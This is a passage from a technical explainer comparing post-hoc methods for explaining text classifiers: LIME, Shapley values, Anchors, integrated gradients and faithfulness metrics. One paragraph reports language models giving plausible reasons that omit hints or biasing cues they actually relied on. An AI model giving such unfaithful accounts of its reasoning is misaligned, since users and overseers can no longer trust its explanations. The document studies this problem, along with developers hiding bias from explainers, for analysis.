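# Explaining Text Classifiers After Training: Attribution, Probing and Neuron-Concept Analysis Compared

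## What does it mean to explain a text classifier after training?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, favourable and unfavourable reviews, or different news topics. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on many correctly labelled texts, adjusting its weights until its labels mostly match the correct ones. The finished classifier outputs a label, and often a probability, without explaining either.

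A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find the reason for a trained classifier's decision without changing the classifier. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of post-hoc methods for language-processing networks, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) argue that these methods suit classifiers that are already in use and whose past decisions must now be explained, and that they can't reduce accuracy. They also report the standard objection, a serious one, that it is unclear why a network built without explanation in mind should yield a true explanation.

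### A news classifier with four categories

One example is a classifier that sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. These categories come from AG News, a dataset that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun introduced in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). They started with 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources, kept the four largest categories, and reduced each article to its title and short description. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the same paper, lists 81,456 World articles but only 41,194 in Sci/Tech. Because the categories were uneven, the researchers drew 30,000 training articles and 1,900 test articles from each, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The dataset is still in use. *ISBC* (2026), which turns numerical summaries of texts into short binary codes, uses all 127,600 items.

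The most accurate model on AG News in that first paper was a linear classifier over phrases of up to five words, which misclassified 7.64% of the test articles. Zhang and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, and it misclassified 13.94%. The linear classifier hardly needs a post-hoc explanation, because each phrase has one weight per category and the weights of the phrases in an article add up to its score for each category.

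A neural classifier puts a step between the words and those final weights. Write it as

f(x) = g(h(x))

where x is the text, h turns x into a list of numbers called activations, and g turns the activations into four probabilities that sum to 1. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, split a classifier in the same way. Suppose h ends in a layer of 64 numbers, as in the LSTM that Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained on AG News for *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, and suppose a single linear layer follows. With a = h(x), the score of category k and its probability are then

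sₖ = wₖ · a + bₖ  and  P(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The function g has 4 × 64 = 256 weights and four constants, and anyone with the model can print them. That doesn't help much, because the seventeenth number in a, for example, depends on the whole article through h. It doesn't stand for a particular word, and nobody gave it a meaning.

Whoever explains the classifier chooses where h ends and g begins. In a twelve-layer network, the split can come after any layer. The later the split, the simpler g is, but the more of the network's computation is hidden in h.

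### Levels of access

Not everyone who wants to explain a classifier can see h(x). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box access (also seeing some internal information) and white-box access (seeing weights, activations and gradients, and being free to retrain the model). A finer scale of five levels is more useful for explaining a classifier.

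An example shows what each level of access allows. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of prompts, reprints an AG News story headlined "Comets, Asteroids and Planets around a Nearby Star (SPACE.com)", whose label is Sci/Tech. Suppose the classifier labels it correctly, and a researcher deletes the word "comets" and runs it again. With access to labels only, the researcher probably still sees Sci/Tech and learns only that this word alone didn't decide the label. With probabilities, the same deletion might show a drop from 0.96 to 0.93. Gradients are the slopes of a category's score with respect to the numbers that encode each input token (a word or a piece of one). One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every token, whereas deletion takes a separate query per token. Access to activations lets the researcher read h(x). At the last level, the researcher can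 also change the activations, for example by setting the seventeenth number to zero, and then run g on the result to see whether the label changes.

How many of these levels are open depends on the kind of classifier. A fine-tuned encoder is a network such as BERT, trained first on general text and then on AG News. Anyone who has the model file can work at every level. The same is true of an open-weight language model, whose developer has published the weights. To use one as a classifier, the user asks for a category in a prompt, takes the network's next-token probabilities for the four categories, and rescales them to sum to 1. "Sci/Tech" may well be several tokens long, so in practice the user has to combine the probabilities of its tokens or let a single letter stand for each category.

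| Access | Fine-tuned encoder | Open-weight language model | Language model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Probabilities | yes | yes, from the label tokens | depends on model and settings |
| Gradients | yes | yes | no |
| Reading activations | yes | yes | no |
| Changing activations | yes | yes | no |

An API is a service that takes text over the network and sends text back, and the "depends" in the last column causes problems in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that several GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread on the same forum, a developer wanted to use logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities, as a confidence signal for classification labels. The API returned them when reasoning was off,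 but returned an empty list once the developer also requested a fixed answer format. Anyone explaining such a classifier may have only its labels to work with.

Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information. People who write about explaining classifiers usually treat them as part of the ordinary output. Under this second convention, which is more convenient, a query-only method needs only inputs and outputs, whether the outputs are labels or probabilities.

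Researchers disagree somewhat about how much testers can learn from queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, and counts it as a strength that query results always reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the findings depend on which ones the tester thought of. They add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while using a biased process internally. Both points hold, because each query shows how the classifier responds to a particular input, but an explanation built from a few hundred queries is a generalisation that may be wrong.

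### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

Researchers often describe a method as "model-agnostic", but they don't all mean the same thing. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) meant that the method treats the classifier as a black box. They could therefore explain random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks in one format, and compare two competing classifiers side by side. They ran the sentence "This is not bad." through a logistic regression on single words and an LSTM on sentence embeddings, and got a bar chart of word weights for each. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses the same strict sense and classifies the analysis of what a neuron responds to as model-specific. According to an earlier version, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, model-agnostic methods by definition cannot have access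 to a model's weights.

By that standard, some papers on neurons and concepts misuse the term "model-agnostic". Das and colleagues apply it to their framework, though its central step is to record the activations of a 64-neuron layer. Jourdan and colleagues apply it to COCKATIEL, which collects last-layer activations, requires them to be non-negative, and breaks them down into concepts. They criticize some earlier techniques that "are not model agnostic and require specific architectures", so they use the term to mean that a method works on more than one network design.

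That is a different advantage and should have its own name, architecture-agnostic. An architecture-agnostic method works on many kinds of neural network but needs access to their activations or gradients. It can't run on a random forest, which has no neurons, or on a neural classifier behind an API that doesn't expose its activations or gradients. A query-only method can run on all of these. Neuron-concept analysis is at best architecture-agnostic.

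### Three questions about one classifier

Attribution scores each word or token by how much it mattered for a particular prediction. In the comet story, "planets" might get a high score and "around" a score near zero.

Probing tests what information a classifier's activations contain. A researcher collects the activations h(x) for many articles, marks which articles mention, say, a court case, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict this from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new articles, the activations carry that information in some form, though g may not use it.

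In neuron-concept analysis, the researcher studies what a single internal unit responds to by finding the articles on which its activation is high and looking for something they have in common.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for the output of a single dimension of any network component. By this count, one layer of the BERT-base model has 768 neurons, and one attention head (a component that moves information between words) has 64. Some authors use the word only for units that follow a nonlinearity, such as the function that replaces negative values with zero. Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed", gerunds or names of cities. For a classifier of whole articles, the property can belong to the text instead, as "mentions a court case" does.

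Many networks compute an activation for each word, so to study a text-level concept, the researcher has to combine the values across the article or use the value at a special marker that represents the whole text. Each neuron then has a column of 7,600 numbers, one for each AG News test article, and each concept has a column of 7,600 yes-or-no labels. In neuron-concept analysis, the researcher looks for neuron columns that correlate with concept columns.

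An attribution is a local explanation because it covers one prediction, while a neuron's label is global because it describes the neuron's behaviour over many inputs. Madsen and colleagues add a level in between, for explanations of one output category. Results at one level don't necessarily carry over to another. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on context. "Oil" might push a story about share prices towards Business and a story about a bombed pipeline towards World, and an average of these effects would describe neither. A global label may also fail to explain a single prediction, since a neuron that usually responds to court cases may have responded to one article because it mentioned a tennis court.

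The two surveys classify these methods differently. Madsen and colleagues arrange the whole field in a grid. One axis is the form of the explanation, from highlighted input words through counterfactuals (edited texts that get a different label) to concepts and general rules. The other axis is what a method needs: queries alone, the dataset, gradients, the table of word embeddings, or full knowledge of the network. Their white-box column is for methods that may use every weight and operation but don't depend on a particular architecture, so it comes close to "architecture-agnostic" in the sense above. A method that describes neurons by rules is at the far corner of the grid because it gives the most abstract kind of explanation and needs both the dataset and white-box access.

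Sajjad and colleagues cover methods that analyse neurons inside the network. They sort these methods into visualisation, corpus statistics, probing, causal interventions and a miscellaneous group, and compare them on seven attributes, including whether a method needs a person in the loop, whether it needs labelled data, and whether its result has any connection with the model's prediction. In their comparison, only the causal methods have that connection. Corpus statistics, the usual source of a neuron's label, do not. Both surveys include probing, but Madsen and colleagues treat it as a way to find out what linguistic information a model holds, while Sajjad and colleagues treat it as a way to rank neurons for a given concept.

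### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that many authors had treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The comet story shows how an explanation can be plausible without showing what the classifier used. The story's text names its source twice, in brackets after the headline and again at the start of the description. Suppose, for illustration, that nearly every training article with the SPACE.com tag was Sci/Tech and that the classifier has come to depend on the tag. An explanation highlights "comets", "asteroids", "planets" and "star", which readers would find plausible. Deleting the tag in both places lowers the probability of Sci/Tech from 0.96 to 0.40. With the tag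 restored, deleting every occurrence of the highlighted words lowers it only to 0.95. Those words are good reasons for calling the story Sci/Tech, but this classifier didn't rely on them, and it would probably mislabel a SPACE.com story about a company's quarterly earnings.

Asking readers could not have caught this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead, as does agreement with explanations that human annotators wrote.

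Even an explanation's usefulness is a poor guide to whether it reflects how the model worked. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation of that prediction.

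When the classifier is a language model, users can ask it for its reasons, but the answers tend to be very plausible and can still leave out what influenced its output. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri et al., 2025) reports experiments in which researchers planted a biasing cue in the prompt and the models gave sensible-sounding reasoning that didn't mention it. In more recent work that the paper cites, reasoning models demonstrably relied on hints but mentioned them in under 20% of the cases tested.

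Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging a method by its degree of faithfulness for one model and task, or for one region of similar inputs. An explanation is a simplified approximation of the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and a standard that rejected a method for a single failure would reject every method. By this measure, a method might be faithful enough for match reports but not for business news.

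## How do attribution methods decide which words mattered?

There are several reasonable ways to define how much a word contributed to a prediction. So two attribution methods can start from the same probabilities, be calculated without arithmetic errors, and still differ on whether a word pushed the prediction up or down.

An invented sentiment classifier and a two-word review are enough to show how this happens. The review is "not good", and the classifier gives these probabilities to the review and its shortened versions:

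| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "good" only | 0.9 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| both | 0.1 |

"Good" alone looks favourable, "not" alone looks slightly unfavourable, and the two together are clearly negative, as they should be.

### Occlusion

The most direct method, occlusion, removes one word and runs the classifier again. The score of word i is f(x) − f(x without i), where f is the classifier's output for "positive". Removing "good" from "not good" raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Removing "not" instead raises it to 0.9, so "not" scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Both scores are negative, which means both words count against "positive".

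Each score measures exactly how the classifier's output changes when only that word is removed. The scores add up to −1.1, but the output for the full review is only 0.4 below the output for the empty one, so they aren't shares of a total. Occlusion can also miss a word that appears twice. If the classifier depends on the SPACE.com tag, which appears twice in the comet story, removing one copy might hardly change the probability, and both copies would then score close to zero.

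### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The explainer first decides at random how many words to keep and which ones, and repeats this to get a few thousand damaged copies of the text. It runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies that keep most of the text count for more. Finally it fits a linear model g, with one coefficient per word, that makes the weighted error

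Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. Users can rarely digest hundreds of coefficients, so LIME keeps only a fixed number of words, and their coefficients are the scores.

Suppose LIME fits a linear model to the four versions of "not good", using each once, with weight 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each one-word version and 0.25 for the empty one. The best fit gives "good" a score of about −0.07 and "not" about −0.57. With equal weights, the scores would be +0.05 and −0.45. As the weights fall off more steeply, the scores approach the −0.3 and −0.8 given by occlusion. The sign of the score for "good" therefore depends on σ, the neighbourhood width, which the person running LIME chooses.

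LIME can still find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless on other text, and this didn't show in its accuracy score.

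The same paper warns that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text, no linear model may describe it faithfully. Users can check for this by looking at the error of the fit. In the "not good" example, the linear model with the falling weights predicts 0.18 for the full review instead of 0.1, and 0.81 for the empty one instead of 0.5. The results also depend on chance, because each run draws new copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME explanations involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't ignore.

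### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically. They proposed three properties that word scores should have. Local accuracy means that the scores, added to a base value, equal the classifier's output for the text. Missingness means that a word absent from the text scores zero. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, the word's score doesn't fall. The only additive scores with all three properties are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

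To find a word's Shapley value, start from the empty text, add the words one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when the word arrives, and average. With N for the set of n words and v(S) for the output when only the words in S are present,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out word i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the words of S come before i.

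The words of the review "not good" can be added in two orders. When "good" comes first, it raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. When it comes after "not", it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.3. Its score is the average, +0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.1 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second, so its score is −0.45. The two scores add up to −0.4, the total change from 0.5 with no words to 0.1 with both.

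Each further word doubles the number of subsets, so nobody computes the formula directly for a news article. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's query-only approximation, gets the same values from a regression like LIME's. They proved that the linear fit returns Shapley values if the weight of a copy that keeps |z| of the M words is

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| words out of M. For a ten-word text, a copy with one word or with nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five words gets about 0.0014. LIME gives low weight to nearly empty copies, whereas KernelSHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete ones. For the empty text and the full text the weight is infinite, which forces the fit through both. In the example, the linear model must then give 0.5 and 0.1 at the two ends. It can only spread its error over the one-word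 reviews, and it ends up 0.35 too low on each, with scores of +0.05 and −0.45 again.

This leaves open what "absent" means. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, v(S) is the expected output given the words in S, averaged over what the rest of the text might have been. In practice they assume that features are independent, so an explainer can fill the gaps regardless of the words that remain. That assumption is poor for language, since "York" is much more likely after "New" than after most other words. Many text explainers put a mask marker in the gap instead. Madsen and colleagues regard the need for valid masked inputs as a major disadvantage of SHAP, because some networks have no mask marker and can't be given one after training.

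The probability the classifier gives the empty review can change even the sign of a word's score. In the example, the Shapley value of "good" is 0.3 − v(∅)/2, where v(∅) is that probability. With v(∅) at 0.5, the score is +0.05. If v(∅) were 0.7 and nothing else changed, the score would be −0.05. Users never submit empty reviews, and developers have little reason to care how the classifier handles one.

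### Anchors

An anchor is a rule instead of a list of scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a set of words that, as long as they stay in the text, keeps the label almost always the same whatever happens to the other words. The precision of a rule A is the share of altered texts containing A that get the original label:

prec(A) = E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), else 0 ], over altered texts z that contain A

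Rules had to have a precision of at least 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each step. It concentrates its queries on candidates whose precision ranking is still uncertain. Of the rules that meet the threshold, it returns the one that applies to the largest share of altered texts.

The classifier labels "not good" negative, since 0.1 is below 0.5. If texts are altered only by deleting words, "not" is an anchor by itself, because the classifier labels both "not good" and "not" negative. Ribeiro and colleagues instead replaced words with others of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones, so that the altered sentences stayed coherent. "Not good" might then become "not bad". If the classifier labels enough of these altered texts positive, "not" alone fails the 0.95 test and the anchor becomes "not" and "good"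 together.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" describes an LSTM trained to predict review sentiment. LIME's explanation of the model's prediction for "This movie is not bad" gave "not" a positive score. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". Anchors were designed for cases like this. The anchor "not" and "bad" applies only to sentences containing both words, so it doesn't invite that mistake.

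In a study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course predicted a model's behaviour on new cases, with the option to answer "I don't know". For a system that answered questions about one image, participants who had seen a LIME explanation made a prediction for 71.5% of the questions and got 57.5% of those predictions right, slightly below the 61.5% they got right with no explanation. With an anchor, they made a prediction for only 31.9% of the questions but got 93.0% of those right. On a dataset about released prisoners, however, about 98% of predictions were right after either one LIME explanation or one anchor. Anchors also work badly near a decision boundary. Explaining a high-salary prediction with a probability of only 0.57 required a rule with nine conditions, which covers very few other people.

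### Gradient methods

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors only need to query the classifier. Gradient methods also need the slope of its output with respect to each number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products. For a linear model, this gives weight times value, which is how people already interpret linear models.

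Methods that score each input by the output's slope can miss inputs that mattered when the output flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise. Something similar can happen when a text classifier gives its label a probability of 99.9%, because small changes to any word barely move that probability.

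Their answer, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred steps, and comparing the sum of the scores with that difference is a good way to check whether it used enough steps. They used the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The scores showed that the network sensibly treated "how many" and "total number" as signs of a numeric answer, but also wrongly treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no answer.

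To apply both gradient methods to "not good", let g and n run from 0 (the word's embedding is all zeros) to 1 (the full embedding), and suppose the probability between these points is

P = 0.5 + 0.4g − 0.1n − 0.7gn

This matches all four probabilities in the example. The slope with respect to g is 0.4 − 0.7n. For the full review, n is 1 and the slope is −0.3, so gradient times input gives "good" the same score as occlusion. Along the line from the baseline to the full review, n rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the slope averages +0.05, so integrated gradients gives "good" its Shapley value. The scores for "not" match in the same way.

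Real networks behave less simply between an input's baseline and real values, so integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs have a baseline of zero and their real values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it equally. Each method has a uniqueness proof based on its own axioms, so the proofs can't settle which is right. They write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", which seems fair.

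### Why the methods disagree about "good"

The formula for P also shows where the two signs come from. "Good" by itself adds 0.4 and "not" by itself subtracts 0.1. If the words acted separately, the full review would get 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it gets 0.1. The 0.7 difference is an interaction, an effect that neither word has without the other.

A method that gives each word one score has to include the interaction in those scores. Occlusion adds the full interaction of −0.7 to each word's score, so "good" gets 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the total counts the interaction twice. Shapley values add half of it to each score, so "good" gets 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05.

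| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| Gradient times input | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| LIME, with the falling weights above | −0.07 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Occlusion measures the effect of deleting a word, and deleting "good" from this review would raise the probability of "positive". The Shapley value is the average effect of adding the word, taken over the orders in which the words could be added, and by that measure "good" raises the probability slightly. People make mistakes when they read a Shapley value as a prediction of what deleting the word would do.

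Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this kind of conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about how it affects their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nineteen counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. Almost all thought the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at signs, rankings and the set of top words.

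Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement also requires the signs to match. For "not good" with k = 2, occlusion and Shapley values have a feature agreement of 1 and a sign agreement of 0.5. The researchers compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples are small, but the responses still suggest that data scientists have no shared procedure for resolving these conflicts.

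*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explainers agree more, and lets developers control how much they disagree. This doesn't suit anyone who wants to explain a classifier already in use, because it replaces that classifier. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, occlusion and gradient times input agree perfectly on "not good", but neither shows that "good" is favourable by itself. Choosing a method by the question it is meant to answer looks more promising, provided that its scores can answer that question.

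### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods can't answer some common questions about what a model does near a given input, such as whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. The theorems cover every method that is complete, as defined above, and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

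A second classifier could give 0.5 to the empty review, 0.55 to "good", 0.05 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good". Its Shapley values would be the same as the first classifier's, +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not". Yet deleting "good" from the full review lowers the second classifier's probability from 0.1 to 0.05 and raises the first one's from 0.1 to 0.4. A user who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether deleting "good" would raise or lower the probability.

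Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result for continuous inputs. For any two behaviours near the input that a user might want to tell apart, uncountably many pairs of models have the same scores but differ in that behaviour. They treat the user's inference as a statistical test and show that no test based on these scores can do better than random guessing if it must work for every model in the class. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores a feature. In the "not good" example, if the empty review had a probability of 0.6, the Shapley value of "good" would be exactly zero, although deleting the word would still quadruple the probability. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

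The proofs assume that the class of possible models can imitate many piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline includes points away from the input. They don't apply to linear models. Text is made of discrete words, and Bilodeau and colleagues say the proofs would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, though the notation would be more complicated. Their experiments used tabular data and images, not text.

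A test that fails in the worst case may still work well for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with results averaged over models, where the methods still often gave wrong answers, but they accept that a user who can justify further assumptions about the model or the data may do better. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers another defence. It argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of −0.45 is a stated part of the difference between two outputs. This is a good reason to use complete scores to account for a difference, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if a word were removed.

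Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model many times. In text classification, occlusion is the simplest way to follow this advice, and their theorems don't apply to it because its scores aren't complete. But the queries have to match the question, since occluding single words won't show what happens when someone deletes two words or rewrites the sentence.

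### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

All these results rest on the assumption that the classifier was not built to deceive. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit LIME and SHAP because both methods evaluate a classifier mainly by its outputs on altered inputs, which often look unusual. As Madsen and colleagues describe the attack, a developer can build a model that behaves acceptably on altered inputs and unethically on real ones. For example, a hiring classifier could reject applicants based on gender when given an ordinary CV, but use qualifications when words are missing. LIME would then show qualifications as deciding the outcome.

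The attack requires a developer who wants to deceive and altered inputs that a program can recognise. Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanations from LIME and SHAP can be faithful only if nobody trained the model with malicious intent. Most in-house debugging meets that condition, since developers have no reason to fool themselves, but an outside auditor cannot assume it. More natural alterations should make the attack harder. The word replacements in *Anchors* produce coherent sentences of the original length, which are probably harder to detect than text with words missing, though a determined developer might still train a detector for them.

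Classifiers that weren't built to deceive can have a milder form of the same problem. If a network never saw broken sentences in training, its outputs on them may be poor evidence of how it processes whole ones. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to Shapley values, which require many odd combinations of present and absent features. Their own method has the problem too, since a half-strength embedding doesn't correspond to any word and, as they acknowledge, an all-zero baseline isn't a valid text.

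### Phrases, interactions and prompted language models

One way to deal with interactions is to score larger pieces of text. If "not good" is a single unit, occlusion and Shapley values both give it a score of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. It calls this result "significantly bleaker" than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proofs rely on complicated functions. It also proves a positive result for group scores. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and a phrase's score doesn't show which of its words mattered.

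*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with ten attribution methods, including occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, and lets users choose whether to score tokens, words or sentences. Words are the default because fragments of words are hard to interpret. For a long report, sentence scores are often more useful. A reader can take in twenty-five sentence scores more easily than six hundred word scores, and removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text behind. Sentences can interact too, as when one makes a claim and the next denies it.

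The alternative is to keep single words and report the interactions separately. For a pair of words, the interaction is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

which for "not good" is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. An explanation that lists +0.4 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and −0.7 for the pair describes the example completely. In longer texts, a pair's interaction varies with the other words present, so methods have to average it over contexts, much as Shapley values average a single word's effect. The list also grows quickly: a fifty-word review has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

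Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) include a version of SHAP with interactions in *EvalxNLP*, their toolkit of eight methods for explaining text classifiers. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned sentiment model misclassified the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". "Masterpiece" is praise in most reviews but mockery in this one, and a single score for the word has to average the two. When they compared the eight methods on a whole set of film reviews, none was best on every property they measured.

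When a language model classifies by prompt, the user has to choose which output token to explain, because each one is a separate prediction. In one of Poché and colleagues' examples, the user selects the word "models" in a continuation for the open-weight model Qwen3-0.6B, and the highest-scoring input token is "language". For a prompted news classifier, the natural choice is the token that names the category. The prompt also contains instructions and a list of categories, which will share the attribution with the article unless the explainer keeps them fixed.

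The user must also choose whether to explain probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Probabilities sum to 1, so a word can raise the probability of Sci/Tech just by lowering the score for Business. Interpreto explains raw scores by default for this reason. An API that returns only labels provides neither probabilities nor raw scores. LIME can still run on yes-or-no outputs, but it gets much less information from each query. Anchors works as well as before, because its precision depends only on whether the label stays the same.

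## How can an attribution be checked against the classifier?

LIME can give "good" a negative score while Shapley values give it a positive one, and researchers have no correct score to check them against. They therefore test attributions indirectly. In most tests, they delete the words an attribution ranks highest and see how the classifier's output changes. In others, they train a classifier to rely on words they planted, so they know what a correct attribution looks like.

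### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, defined two deletion tests that are still in wide use. Let x be the text, r the words that the attribution ranks highest, and P(k | ·) the probability of the category k that the classifier chose for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = P(k | x) − P(k | x without r)

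sufficiency = P(k | x) − P(k | r alone)

Suppose the news classifier gives a football report a probability of 0.90 for Sports, and an attribution ranks "striker", "penalty" and "goalkeeper" highest. The probability falls to 0.35 when those three words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. It falls to 0.80 when only those words are kept, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because the score measures how far the probability falls when the classifier is given only the chosen words.

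An attribution can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If the report also contained "midfielder" and "offside", deleting the top three words might lower the probability only to 0.85, although those three words alone would still give 0.80. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.05. This low score wouldn't show that the attribution was wrong, because the remaining words would be enough to support the prediction without the top three.

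Both scores also depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and compare the result with that of a random ranking. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, LIME's average comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings, and its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330. They also tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token's representation counts inside the network. Attention was more plausible than LIME, in that it agreed better with the evidence people had marked, but it was less faithful by this test, with a comprehensiveness of only 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

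### Six metrics compared by diagnosticity

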